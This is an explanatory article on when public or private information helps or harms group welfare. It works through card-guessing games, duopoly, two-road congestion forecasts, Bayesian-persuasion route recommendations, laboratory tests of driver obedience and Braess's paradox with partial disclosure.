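# Does transparency help or harm welfare in multi-agent systems? Evidence from simulated traffic networks and stock markets

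## What transparency and welfare mean when agents interact

In a multi-agent system, several decision-makers, called agents, affect one another's results. The agents may be drivers on a road network, traders at a stock exchange, or computer programs that bargain for their users. Transparency is how much the agents can observe of the system's state, including what other agents have done. A traffic app increases transparency, as does a rule that makes an exchange publish every trade. Does more transparency make the agents better off as a group?

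Transparency sometimes helps a group of agents and sometimes makes it worse off, even when the information is true, free and easy to use. Information helps each agent pursue its own goals, but when those goals conflict, better-informed agents can harm one another more than the information helps them. A lone decision-maker never faces this problem. There is no general theorem that full disclosure or secrecy is better for groups, so researchers study one system at a time, often by simulation. In some systems, the best level of transparency lies between the two.

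### A lone decision-maker can ignore what it learns

Suppose a guesser wins 6 dollars for naming the colour of a card from a deck that is half red and half black. Without seeing the card, the guesser earns 3 dollars on average. A clear look raises the average to 6 dollars, and a look through frosted glass that gives the right colour 70% of the time raises it to 4.20 dollars. If the glass is too thick to reveal anything about the colour, the average stays at 3 dollars. It cannot fall lower, because the guesser can always ignore the look and guess as before.

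The statistician Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, generalized this idea. Following Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, he called one source of information more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any result attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. The modern statement usually relies on garbling, which *Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains. One source is a garbling of another if someone could produce its signals by adding noise to the other's signals. The frosted view of the card is a garbling of the clear one. Blackwell's theorem is that one source is a garbling of another exactly when every decision-maker who updates beliefs by the rules of probability does at least as well with the other source, whatever the decision. The 1951 paper proved this for two possible states of the world, and the general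 finite case followed in 1953.

The value of a source of information is

```
V = Σ_d  max_a  Σ_s  u(a, s) · p(d | s) · p(s)
```

where s is the state of the world, d the signal, a the action and u the payoff. For each signal the decision-maker picks the best action, and the formula adds up the results. Someone without the signal has to pick one action for all cases, which moves the maximum outside the first sum. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of a sum, so the signal cannot have negative value.

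Most real decisions come in sequences, and the state changes between them. Åström (1965) treated this case in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. As Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2024) summarise the result in *Transparency as Delayed Observability in Multi-Agent Systems*, a single agent's cumulative reward rises with how much of the state it can observe. This follows from applying the same inequality at each step. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019) applies this reasoning to an owner who must decide when to inspect and repair a structure. Under the best possible plan, an inspection never has negative value, and the owner always inspects if informative inspections are free. A single agent also does worse when information arrives late. *Markov Decision Processes with State-Information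 Lag* uses the loss from seeing the state one step late to measure the value of better information.

The guarantee holds only if the decision-maker maximises expected payoff and knows the probabilities that relate the signals to the state. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, show that information can have negative value for someone who knows those probabilities only in part and dislikes the ambiguity. They cite an experiment in which most ambiguity-averse subjects behaved that way. The guarantee also requires that nobody else changes their behaviour because the decision-maker is better informed, which is usually false when agents interact.

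### What changes when others react

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, retell an example by Bassan and colleagues with two guessers. Player 1 names a colour aloud, and then Player 2 names one. If they name the same colour, each gets 2 dollars. If they differ, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, Player 2 does best to contradict Player 1, and each earns 3 dollars on average. When both have seen it, Player 2 will name the true colour whatever Player 1 says, so Player 1 can do no better than name it too. Each then gets 2 dollars, one less than the average when neither had seen the card.

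The players would like to go back to guessing blind, but they cannot rely on each other to do it. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. "Name any colour, then contradict" is an equilibrium when the card is face down, but not when it is face up, because either player could then gain by using what they see.

The same payoffs show that the harm can come from what others know about one's knowledge. If Player 1 peeks in secret, Player 2 keeps contradicting and Player 1 earns 6 dollars every time, but if Player 2 knows that Player 1 has peeked, Player 2 copies the answer and both go back to earning 2 dollars. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, used this kind of difference to object to the classical examples of harmful information, which compare the equilibria of two separate games. Neyman argued that the comparison should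 be made within one larger game, and showed that a player in that game cannot end up worse off when only that player's information improves. This answers the puzzle about private knowledge but offers little reassurance about a public announcement, where everybody learns the information and knows that the others have learned it.

Information about other agents' actions can hurt in the same way. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of two firms that make the same good. Suppose, for illustration, that the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If the second firm sees the first one's output before choosing, the first makes 6 units, because it knows that the second's best reply is then 3. The price falls to 3,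 and the firms earn 18 and 9. The second firm would like to promise to make 4 units regardless of what it sees, but the promise is not credible, because once the first firm has made 6, making 4 would earn the second 8 instead of 9.

In some games, more information cannot hurt the player who receives it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel show this for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the total cannot improve either. Agents with a single shared goal resemble a lone decision-maker, and Zhang and colleagues prove that neither voting nor debate among such agents can be more informative than pooling everything they privately know. *Positive value of information in games*, by Bassan, Gossner, Scarsini and Zamir (2003), describes a wider class of games in which all players benefit from more information.

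Traffic and trade mostly fall outside these safe classes because the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that almost any game allows some small change that gives a player less information and a higher payoff, unless the modeller restricts which changes are possible. A regulator cannot tell from this result whether a particular disclosure would be harmful. Bertschinger and colleagues also point out that a game can have several equilibria both before and after a disclosure, and that the measured effect then depends on which two are compared.

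Many of the harmful cases arise from an externality, which is a harm or benefit to others that an agent ignores when making a choice. Suppose each car on a road adds 10 minutes to everyone's trip, so that with three cars, each trip takes 30 minutes. A fourth driver who joins expects a 40-minute trip but ignores the 10 minutes added to each of the other three trips. Weller (2017) argues in *Challenges for Transparency* that better information makes agents more efficient at serving themselves, which can make the outcome worse for everyone when there are externalities.

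### Whose welfare, and by which formula

Social welfare is a single score for how well the whole group does. The most common formula is the sum of all agents' payoffs, which requires deciding who belongs to the group. In the example of the two firms, letting the second firm see the first one's output cuts their joint profit from 32 to 27. But the buyers get 9 units at a price of 3 instead of 8 units at a price of 4, and their gain (the most they would have paid, minus what they did pay) rises from 32 to 40.5. The total for firms and buyers rises from 64 to 67.5. The disclosure therefore lowers welfare if the group is only the firms, but raises it if the group includes the buyers.

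A sum also doesn't reflect how payoffs are divided among the agents. If two traders earn 10 each under one rule, and 18 and 4 under another, the second rule has the higher sum, 22 to 20. Dwarakanath and colleagues instead multiply the average payoff by a measure of equality that equals 1 when everyone earns the same and falls as payoffs become more unequal. One of their two versions of this measure is based on the Theil index, a standard measure of inequality. With it, the result is the geometric mean, which for two traders is the square root of their payoffs multiplied together. The first rule then scores 10 and the second about 8.5, so the ranking reverses. This version works only when every payoff is positive, which limits its use for traders, who can lose money.

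Neither formula is the correct one, so a finding that some level of transparency is "best" always means best for certain agents under a certain score.

### Ways to turn transparency up or down

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, use the term "information policy" for the choice of what to disclose, to whom and in how much detail. To look for a best degree of transparency, a researcher needs some part of that policy that can go up or down by steps. The literature offers several:

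- Delay: everyone gets the information, but an exchange reports each trade some time after it happens.
- Precision: a negotiator learns only that the other side prefers apples to pears, or learns the exact value it puts on each.
- The share of agents informed: a road authority sends news of an accident to a third of the drivers and not to the rest.
- Aggregation: a regulator publishes the average security spending of a group of firms, and keeps each firm's own figure back.
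- Who may observe whom: two bargainers disclose their price limits to a mediator but not to each other.

A partial disclosure policy reveals some information but not all of it. Some of these policies send a public signal, which is the same for all agents, while others send private signals, which can differ from agent to agent. The distinction matters because an agent that receives a public signal also knows what the others have heard.

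Partial disclosure need not involve falsehood. In *Partial Observability Approach for the Optimal Transparency Problem in Multi-Agent Systems*, Arefizadeh, Bolouki and colleagues (2021) object to policies that make a message less accurate, because they consider this a degree of disinformation. A group average, a late trade report and a ranking without the numbers all limit what agents learn without telling them anything false.

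However, two disclosures cannot always be ranked by transparency. For example, one regulator might publish the average for firms A and B and the average for firms C and D, while another pairs A with C and B with D. Nobody could reconstruct either announcement from the other, so neither is a garbling of the other, and Blackwell's ordering does not rank them. A degree of transparency makes sense along one scale at a time, such as the length of a delay.

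Observing the state of a system is different from knowing its rules. A driver may understand how congestion builds up without knowing how many cars are on the bridge this morning. In game theory, players have complete information when they all know the rules, the available actions and everyone's payoffs, and perfect information when they also see one another's moves. Arefizadeh and colleagues use "level of transparency" for both kinds of knowledge, but their model varies only what players see of one another's latest actions.

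In writing on artificial intelligence, "transparency" often has a third meaning, explaining how an algorithm works. Weller lists eight purposes of transparency, most of this kind, such as helping a developer find faults, letting a loan applicant challenge a refusal, or allowing an expert to trace the cause of a crash. This kind of transparency is independent of whether others in the market can see a trading program's orders. For example, an exchange can show every order from a program that no one understands.

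### Simulating the agents

In small models, theorists can write down every agent's payoff and solve for the equilibrium. To keep the equations solvable, they usually have to assume few agents, or identical ones, and simple choices. An agent-based simulation is a computer model that replaces the equations for the whole system with a decision rule for each agent. The researcher then observes what happens when the agents interact. Axtell and Farmer, in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, note that the rule can be as general as seeking greater utility or as specific as cutting prices by 5% when inventories are too high. The agents may settle into an equilibrium or keep adjusting to one another for as long as the program runs.

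Each simulation run proves only that its starting conditions and rules are enough to produce its outcome, which Axtell and Farmer liken to a sufficiency theorem. Other conditions might produce the same outcome, and the same conditions might not produce it under a different sequence of random events. Researchers therefore repeat the run many times with different random numbers and report the spread of results.

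To find the best degree of transparency, a researcher fixes one level, such as a delay of ten steps, and lets the agents adapt until their behaviour suits it. The researcher then measures welfare over many runs and repeats the process at other levels. The best degree for that simulated system is the peak of the resulting curve of welfare against transparency.

The card game shows that adaptation is the most important step. Suppose a simulation shows both players the card, but Player 2 keeps contradicting Player 1 out of habit. One of them is always right, so the total stays at 6 dollars and the disclosure looks harmless to the group. The total falls to 4 dollars only after both players have adjusted. Dwarakanath and colleagues therefore use learning agents, which develop strategies by trial and error to raise their own rewards, and train them separately for each delay. A newer alternative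 is the language-model agent, in which a large language model makes choices based on a text prompt. Experiments with these agents show how particular models respond to a disclosure, which may differ from how well-practised, self-interested agents would respond.

The single-agent guarantee holds for the best possible strategy, which a learning agent may not reach in training, particularly when it has more information to process. A fall in welfare at high transparency could therefore come from poor learning rather than from agents reacting to one another. One way to check is to freeze all agents but one and train that one with more information. If it still does worse than it did with less information, the training is at fault.

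*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) surveys a method that combines simulation with game theory. Researchers use simulated runs to estimate the payoffs from each combination of strategies, then analyse the estimated game for equilibria. Designers can use the same approach to choose rules whose equilibria meet some goal, a task known as empirical mechanism design, and the degree of transparency can be one of those rules. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) warns that accurate payoff estimates can still give an inaccurate total for the worst equilibrium, because a small error in the payoffs can change which sets of strategies count as equilibria. If a simulation estimates each of ten agents' payoffs to within 1 unit, it estimates their total for any given set of strategies to within 10, but there is no such bound for the worst equilibrium.

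## Two roads whose condition drivers do not know

Suppose drivers can take either of two roads to work. Rain, accidents and roadworks slow the roads on some days. Drivers know how often this happens, but not whether it has happened today. A traffic service can see the current condition of the roads and decides what to tell the drivers. The agents are the drivers, the hidden state is the condition of the roads, and the welfare score is the average travel time of all drivers, where lower is better.

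*Does Providing Information to Drivers Reduce Traffic Congestion?* (Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey, 1991) models a morning rush hour in which each commuter chooses a departure time and one of two routes, and each route's capacity varies at random. Expected travel costs fall if every driver learns the capacities exactly, but they may rise if the information is imperfect, because drivers can change their departure times in ways that worsen congestion. For instance, if the radio wrongly reports a clear road, commuters may leave later and closer together than usual and end up in the same queue.

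A lone commuter could not lose on average from an imperfect report if they knew how reliable it was. The loss comes from how other commuters respond to the same report. Thirty years later, *The value of pre-trip information on departure time and route choice* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2021) returned to commuters who choose both a route and a departure time, because it was still unclear whether inaccurate information always reduces total travel costs.

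The 1991 result holds for that model of the rush hour, but in a simpler model, where drivers choose only their route, even a perfectly accurate report can lengthen the average trip.

### A perfect forecast that slows traffic down

Suppose road A takes s·x² units of time, where x is the share of drivers on it, and road B takes 1 + s(1−x)². Road A is shorter, since it takes no time when empty, while an empty road B takes 1 unit. The number s, which measures how badly traffic slows both roads, is 1 on good days and 5 on bad days, and the two are equally likely.

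There are so many drivers that no single driver noticeably affects the traffic. In equilibrium, if drivers use both roads, the roads must have the same expected travel time, or some drivers would switch. Transport researchers call this a Wardrop equilibrium. The table compares the equilibrium when all drivers know s, the equilibrium when none do, and the split that a planner would impose to minimise the average travel time.

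| | Share on A, good day | Average time, good day | Share on A, bad day | Average time, bad day | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers know s | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| No driver knows s | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Planner's split | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.73 | 1.20 |

On bad days the forecast moves some drivers from A to B and cuts the average travel time from 2.00 to 1.80, but on good days it does more harm than that. Informed drivers crowd onto road A until it takes as long as the empty road B, so everyone spends 1 unit on the road. Each driver who switches to A ignores the delay this causes everyone already there. Without the forecast, a third of drivers take B, where they spend 1.11 units on a good day while drivers on A spend 0.44. They would switch if they knew. Their ignorance keeps A fast, and in this example it happens to produce exactly the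 split that a planner would choose for a good day.

A less accurate forecast does less harm, but it still does some. If drivers know s, setting the two travel times equal gives x = 1/2 + 1/(2s), and everyone's travel time is

```
T(s) = (s + 2 + 1/s) / 4
```

Drivers who have only a forecast behave as if s were its expected value, so their expected travel time is T at that value. Without a forecast, the expected value is 3, and T(3) = 1.33. A forecast that is right 80% of the time moves the expected value to 1.8 or 4.2 and gives an average travel time of 1.35. A perfect forecast gives the average of T(1) and T(5), 1.40. T curves upwards, so spreading the expected values further apart always raises the average. If all drivers hear the same message, average travel time is therefore lowest here when the message tells them nothing about s.

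### What makes the forecast harmful

Lindsey, Daniel and colleagues (2014) found in *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions* that information is more likely to reduce welfare when travel times are convex (each extra car adds more delay than the one before), when one road is appreciably faster than the other when both are empty, when shocks are similar in size on both roads, and when the roads tend to be bad on the same days.

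Changing the example one feature at a time shows how these conditions work. To remove convexity, we can replace the squares with straight lines, so that A takes s·x and B takes 1 + s(1−x). The average is then 2.00 with or without the forecast, because the gain on bad days exactly cancels the loss on good days. If the squares stay but both roads take no time when empty, drivers always split evenly and the forecast changes nothing.

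For a traffic service, the most important change is to let each road have good and bad days independently of the other. Uninformed drivers' trips still take 1.33 on average, since they still expect s to be 3 on both roads, but informed drivers' trips now average 1.26. The forecast helps because drivers can use it to see which road is better that day. When only road A is bad, for example, half the drivers take B and everyone's trip takes 1.25. If the roads instead have their good and bad days together, the forecast is much less useful for choosing between them, and on good days it mainly leads everyone to take the shorter road.

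In a companion paper of the same title, Rapoport, Gisches and colleagues (2014) adapted the model to a finite number of players and tested these predictions in the laboratory. Participants chose between two routes under different capacity scenarios, with and without information about travel conditions, and earned money based on their performance. The model predicts that information raises total expected travel costs when the two routes' capacities rise and fall together, given convex costs and unequal empty-road costs, and lowers them when the capacities vary independently. The results supported both predictions. Participants who changed route more often also earned less.

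This is good evidence that the harm does not depend on drivers having the unlimited calculating power that theorists assume. It is weaker evidence of how often real roads meet the conditions for harm, since the experimenters chose roads that did. Bad weather slows neighbouring roads together, while an accident usually blocks only one, so the same traffic service could harm drivers by reporting one kind of event and help them by reporting the other.

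Other theoretical results make full disclosure look safer. *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2023) considers drivers who do not know how many others are travelling. In its opening example, the travel time on one road equals the amount of traffic on it, and the other road always takes 5/6. Total traffic is 1/2 or 1, with equal chance. Uninformed drivers all take the first road, and the expected total travel time is 0.625. If a service announces the traffic level, a sixth of the drivers switch to the other road on busy days, and the expected total falls to 0.542.

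Griesbach and colleagues proved that, when travel times rise linearly with traffic, full disclosure is guaranteed to be at least as good as any other public message if and only if the network is series-parallel, meaning it can be built by joining roads end to end or side by side. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers proved the same for drivers who do not know the empty-road times. Two parallel roads form a series-parallel network, but adding a shortcut between them makes it no longer series-parallel, and information about the shortcut can itself do harm. When Griesbach and colleagues ran their method on real-world networks, which were not series-parallel, full disclosure was still very often the best public message.

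### Telling only some of the drivers

The best public message can still leave traffic far from the best possible flow. Suppose a safe road always takes 1 unit of time, however many drivers use it. A risky road takes x on good days and x + 2 on bad days, where x is the share of drivers on it. Good and bad days are equally likely.

If drivers don't know the risky road's condition, they expect it to take x + 1, so everyone takes the safe road and spends 1. If they do know, they avoid the risky road on bad days and again spend 1. On good days they switch to it as long as it is faster, which is until all of them are on it and it also takes 1. Any vaguer public forecast also leaves the average at 1, because drivers fill the risky road until its expected time reaches 1, or leave it empty if that time starts above 1.

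A planner would send half the drivers down the risky road on good days. They would spend 0.5 and the others 1, for an average of 0.75. On bad days the planner would send nobody down it, and the average would be 1. The average over both kinds of day would be 0.875.

The service can get this result without giving orders. On good days it picks half the drivers at random and privately recommends the risky road to them, and it recommends the safe road to the rest. On bad days it recommends the safe road to everyone. Drivers know this rule but see only their own message. Whether they gain by obeying, when the others obey, depends on which message they get:

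- A driver who hears "risky" knows that it is a good day. The risky road takes 0.5 and the safe road 1, so the driver obeys.
- A driver who hears "safe" cannot be sure. The chance of hearing "safe" is one half on a good day and 1 on a bad day, so the chance that today is good is 1/3. The risky road would take 0.5 on a good day and 2 on a bad day, which averages 1.5. The safe road takes 1, so the driver obeys.

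The recommendation to take the safe road works because drivers can receive it on both good and bad days. On a good day, a driver who receives it would be better off on the risky road, and would go there if the service revealed the state.

Telling the plain truth to half the drivers and nothing to the other half gives the same average. The informed half take the risky road on good days. To the uninformed half, the risky road offers 0.5 or 2, which averages 1.25, so they stay on the safe road. If the service informs a share f of the drivers, the average time is

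```
1 − f(1−f)/2
```

which is 1 when f is 0, falls to 0.875 when f is one half, and climbs back to 1 when f is 1. Measured by the share of drivers informed, the best degree of transparency here is exactly in the middle.

If the same half of the drivers always get the information, they average 0.75 and the others stay at 1. Nobody is worse off than under full disclosure, but the advantage is permanent. Choosing a new half every day gives each driver an average of 0.875.

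Drivers can undo the scheme by comparing messages, because if one friend hears "risky", the whole group can infer that it is a good day. The scheme also requires drivers to believe that the service follows its rule. And the service may not control who receives its messages. *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (2019) addresses this last problem. In its model, a central authority designs a signal about a road prone to incidents, and some travellers cannot receive the signal or choose not to use it.

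### When drivers gain by following a recommendation

The theory behind such schemes is called Bayesian persuasion. A sender commits to a rule for which messages to send in each state, and the receivers, who know the rule, use the message to update their beliefs. In *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (2017, reprinted in 2025), Das, Kamenica and Mirka applied this theory to roads in uncertain condition and showed that suitable messages can reduce congestion and improve social welfare. In *Information design in Bayesian routing games* (2023), Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como studied private messages to drivers choosing between two roads whose delays rise linearly with traffic. They found that a planner can reach the best possible flow more easily when the condition of the roads is more uncertain.

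In their longer study, *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025) give the general theory. They first proved that a planner who uses private messages loses nothing by sending only route recommendations that drivers want to follow. Whatever message a driver receives, the planner could instead recommend the route the driver would choose after receiving it, and the driver would have no reason to refuse. Game theorists call this the revelation principle.

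A set of recommendations has to satisfy an obedience condition. For a finite number of states, it is

```
Σ_s  p(s) · π(r | s) · [ t_r(s) − t_q(s) ]  ≤  0      for all routes r and q
```

where p(s) is the probability of state s, π(r | s) is the share of drivers whom the planner sends to route r in that state, and t_r(s) is the travel time on route r when everyone obeys. In words, a driver who hears "take r" must not expect any other route q to be faster. For drivers told to take the safe road in the example above, the sum is ½·½·(1 − 0.5) + ½·1·(1 − 2) = −0.375, so they obey. If the risky road took x + 1.2 on bad days, the sum would be slightly above zero and they would gamble on the risky road instead.

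Ambrogio and colleagues asked when the planner's ideal flow passes this test. In one of their examples, the travel time on one road is 2 plus the share of drivers on it. The travel time on the other road is either 1.8 + k or 1.8 − k, with equal chance, plus the share of drivers on that road. Full disclosure and silence both give an average travel time of 2.40 for any k between 0 and 0.8. This illustrates one of their general results, that full disclosure and silence give the same average travel time if delays rise linearly with traffic, only the empty-road times are random, and drivers use every route in both cases.

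Private recommendations do better, and the gain grows with k. With k = 0.8 they achieve the planner's ideal of 2.315, which is only 3.5% below 2.40, so the theory does not predict a large saving on every pair of roads. Drivers will follow the recommendations that produce the ideal flow only when k is at least 0.6. The first road is slower on average when empty, so drivers sent there must have reason to expect that the other road would be no faster. With k = 0.6, the recommendation makes it just likely enough that the other road is in bad condition that both roads have an expected time of 2.5. With k = 0.2, a driver told to take the first road would expect 2.46 there and 2.37 on the other, and would disobey. The planner must then use recommendations that do better than both no information and full disclosure but fall short of the ideal.

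For two roads on which travel time rises by the same amount as the share of drivers, the exact condition is

```
σ² ≥ d(2 − d)
```

where σ² is the variance of the difference between the empty-road times and d is the gap between their averages. The condition assumes that the ideal flow uses both roads in every state. If the roads are equally fast on average, d is zero and recommendations can always achieve the ideal. A larger gap needs more uncertainty to overcome it. This is how uncertainty helps the planner: drivers with little to learn from a message have little reason to follow it.

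With three parallel roads, equal averages are no longer enough to make drivers follow recommendations. Suppose a storm raises or lowers the time on road 1, changes the time on road 2 by one and a half times as much in the same direction, and leaves road 3 unchanged. In the ideal flow, the planner sends more drivers to road 1 when its time falls. A driver told to take road 1 therefore infers that its time has probably fallen and that road 2's has fallen further, so the driver takes road 2 instead. Independent shocks remove this problem on parallel roads with equal averages, but Ambrogio and colleagues give an example of a more complicated network in which drivers would still disobey.

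### Recommendations in the laboratory

All these results assume that drivers work out what a message implies and trust the others to obey. *Persuade or Price?* (Lu, 2025) tested this assumption by adapting the model of Das and colleagues for groups of five. In each round, a player chose between an uncertain box, which stands for a road that may be under construction, and a shared box, which stands for a road that gets congested. The uncertain box gave 30 points in a good round and 10 in a bad round, and good and bad rounds were equally likely. The shared box gave 30 − 5X points if X players chose it.

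The group does best when nobody chooses the shared box in a good round and two players choose it in a bad round. The computer therefore recommended the uncertain box to everyone in good rounds. In bad rounds it recommended the shared box to two players picked at random and the uncertain box to the other three. Eighty-five students played ten rounds without recommendations and ten with them, in new groups each round. Another 85 played ten ordinary rounds and then ten in which choosing the shared box cost 5 points.

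Players followed 75% of the recommendations. In bad rounds, the average number who chose the shared box rose from 1.73 to 2.49, past the target of two. Of the players told to take the shared box, 81% did so, and 29% of those told to stay away in bad rounds also took it. In good rounds, where nobody should choose the shared box, the average fell from 1.90 to 1.28. The 5-point charge lowered the average from 2.00 to 1.38 in bad rounds and from 1.85 to 1.33 in good rounds.

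Lu attributes the disobedience to strategic gambling, in which players told to avoid the shared box bet that others would obey and leave it uncrowded. The payoffs make this explanation doubtful. A player told to take the uncertain box could expect 22.5 points from it. The shared box would bring 21.25 on average if all the others obeyed, so the gamble was slightly unprofitable even in the best case. At the rates at which players chose the shared box, it brought only about 17.7. Players who disobeyed this message therefore gave up nearly 5 points on average, which looks more like a mistake than a strategy. Experience did not correct it, as the number of players choosing the shared box in bad rounds rose slightly over the ten rounds.

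Lu also reports that the recommendations reduced welfare, measured as the group's total payoff, from 92.8 to 87.3 points out of a possible 110. But under the payoff rule, the choices Lu recorded imply a rise from about 95 to about 101 points if good and bad rounds count equally. The total improved in good rounds and hardly changed in bad rounds, where the group earns 70 points if two players choose the shared box and still earns 65 if one or three do. The same calculation for the charge gives a rise from about 96 to 101 points if the money collected counts as part of the total. The experiment shows that recommendations increased crowding in bad rounds, but not that they made the group worse off.

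Lu's paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether players could see the state before choosing. In the rounds without recommendations or charges, an average of 1.88 players chose the shared box when the state was good and 1.87 when it was bad. Lu takes this as a sign that players ignored information on their screens, but the same result would also be expected if the screens did not show the state.

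*For the 'Greater Good'* (Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol, 2024) compared recommendations directly with full disclosure in a much larger experiment, with 2,600 people recruited online and put in groups of four. Group members chose in a random order between two options with two places each. The task had no roads or gradual congestion, and the externality was that one person could take a place that another needed more. One option paid everyone 300 points, and the other paid different people different amounts. Participants learned nothing about their own amount, learned it exactly, or received a recommendation designed to maximise the group's total.

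In one version, the variable option gave 100, 300 or 500 points, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. Its average equals the fixed option's, so even a little information should be enough to decide the choice, as it is for drivers choosing between two roads that are equally fast on average. Theory predicts that everyone follows the recommendations and that recommendations do better than full disclosure. In the other version, the variable option gave 0, 200 or 400 points with the same probabilities. The fixed option is then so much better on average that a self-interested person should ignore any advice to take the variable one, so recommendations should do no better than giving no information.

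| Average group total, in points | No information | Recommendation | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options equal on average | 1,195 | 1,262 | 1,278 |
| Fixed option better on average | 1,010 | 1,031 | 1,077 |

When the two options were equal, recommendations and full information both did better than no information, but the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance. Only 74% of participants followed the recommendation, whereas theory predicts 100%. When the options were unequal, full information was clearly best, and the small advantage of recommendations over no information could also be due to chance. In this case, 38% of those advised to take the variable option did so, although it was against their interest.

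Dasgupta and colleagues found that obedience against one's own interest came largely from people who had misunderstood the game. Few participants said they had wanted to help their group or please the experimenters. About 63% of participants failed at least one comprehension question. However, misunderstanding did not explain the disobedience in the version with equal options, where people who had failed a question chose about as well as those who had not. They also describe an experiment by Ziegler in which two players received either private or public signals. When one player's action made the same action less attractive to the other, as on a congested road, the private signal did not have its predicted advantage because players followed it less often.

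In both large tests of recommendations, about three in four people obeyed, although in theory all of them should have. Suppose a quarter of the drivers in the example with the safe and the risky road do the opposite of what they hear. On good days the mistakes cancel out, so half the drivers still take the risky road and the average stays at 0.75. On bad days a quarter end up on the risky road and spend 2.25 there, which raises the average to 1.31. The average over both kinds of day is 1.03, compared with 0.875 if everyone obeys. Uninformed or fully informed drivers who made the wrong choice equally often would average 1.06, so the advantage of private recommendations shrinks from 0.125 to 0.03.

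## A shortcut that only some drivers know about

The drivers in the previous examples knew every road but not its condition that day. Drivers may also not know that a road exists until a navigation app shows it. The agents are again the drivers, and the welfare score is their average travel time. The degree of transparency is the number of drivers who know about one particular road.

### Six cars and a link

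Six cars travel from a suburb to a city every morning, either through a northern junction, N, or through a southern junction, S. If x cars use a road, it takes the following time:

| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Suburb to N | 10x |
| N to city | 50 + x |
| Suburb to S | 50 + x |
| S to city | 10x |
| Link from N to S | 10 + x |

Each ordinary route has a narrow road, where every extra car slows the others by 10 minutes, and a long road, where it slows them by 1 minute. Without the link, three cars use each route and every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. A driver who changed routes would take 94 minutes.

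The link lets a driver use both narrow roads and avoid both long ones. When everyone knows about it, two cars take the northern route, two take the southern route and two take the link. Each narrow road then carries four cars. A trip on the northern or southern route takes 40 + 52 = 92 minutes, and a trip over the link takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92. A driver who left the link would take 93 minutes, and any other change of route would take 103, so this split is an equilibrium.

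The extra road makes every trip 9 minutes longer. This effect is called Braess's paradox, after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who described it in German in 1968 (translated as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005). A planner who could assign routes would leave the extra road empty. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a central program by trial and error to direct the six drivers one after another. It learned to send nobody over the extra road, and the trips took 498 minutes in total, or 83 each.

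### Drivers find out one at a time

Weller turns the paradox into a case of transparency by supposing that the link was always there but hidden, until someone truthfully announced it. If the announcement reaches only some of the drivers, the results are:

| Drivers who know | Northern route | Southern route | Over the link | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 cars, 83 min | 3 cars, 83 min | – | 83 |
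| One | 2 cars, 82 min | 3 cars, 93 min | 1 car, 81 min | 87.3 |
| Two | 2 cars, 92 min | 2 cars, 92 min | 2 cars, 92 min | 92 |
| All six | 2 cars, 92 min | 2 cars, 92 min | 2 cars, 92 min | 92 |

Suppose the first driver to learn of the shortcut used to take the northern route. The driver still uses the northern narrow road but then becomes the fourth car on the southern one. This saves the driver 2 minutes and the two remaining northern drivers 1 minute each, but it adds 10 minutes to each of the three southern drivers' trips. The group's total travel time rises by 26 minutes. Nobody can gain by switching, because the informed driver would spend at least 83 minutes on an ordinary route and a southern driver who moved north would still spend 93.

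If a southern driver then learns of the link and takes it, that driver's trip drops from 93 minutes to 92. Every driver's trip now takes 92 minutes, and the group's total travel time has risen by another 28 minutes.

With two or three informed drivers, there is also an equilibrium in which only one of them uses the link and the others stay on the northern route, which takes 82 minutes. This equilibrium is fragile because a southern driver loses nothing by moving north. That move would slow the northern route to 93 minutes. An informed driver there would then switch to the link, and every trip would take 92 minutes. With four or more informed drivers, only the 92-minute equilibrium remains.

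The pattern is simpler if traffic can divide like water, as most of the theory assumes. If k of the six units of traffic know about the link, and k is at most 2, the travel times are

```
informed drivers:     70 + 11k
uninformed drivers:   83 + 4.5k
```

Informed and uninformed drivers have the same travel time, 92, when k is 2, and informing more drivers changes nothing after that. Below that point, informed drivers are always faster, so every driver has a reason to want the information. But once k passes about 1.2, a fifth of the traffic, even informed drivers are slower than everyone was when nobody knew about the shortcut. The average travel time rises as soon as any drivers are informed, so it is best to inform no one, whereas on the safe and risky roads of the previous section it was best to inform half the drivers.

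The best number also depends on how busy the roads are. Braess and colleagues report that with two cars, both use the link and spend 52 minutes, instead of 61 if they did not know about it. With 20 cars, the narrow roads are so crowded that nobody uses the link. Under the same travel times, telling everyone about the link does harm only when there are between about 2.6 and 8.9 units of traffic. A review in *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026) describes a similar general finding for the classic network, where the paradox occurs only at intermediate demand. Telling everyone about the link could therefore help drivers at night and harm them during the day.

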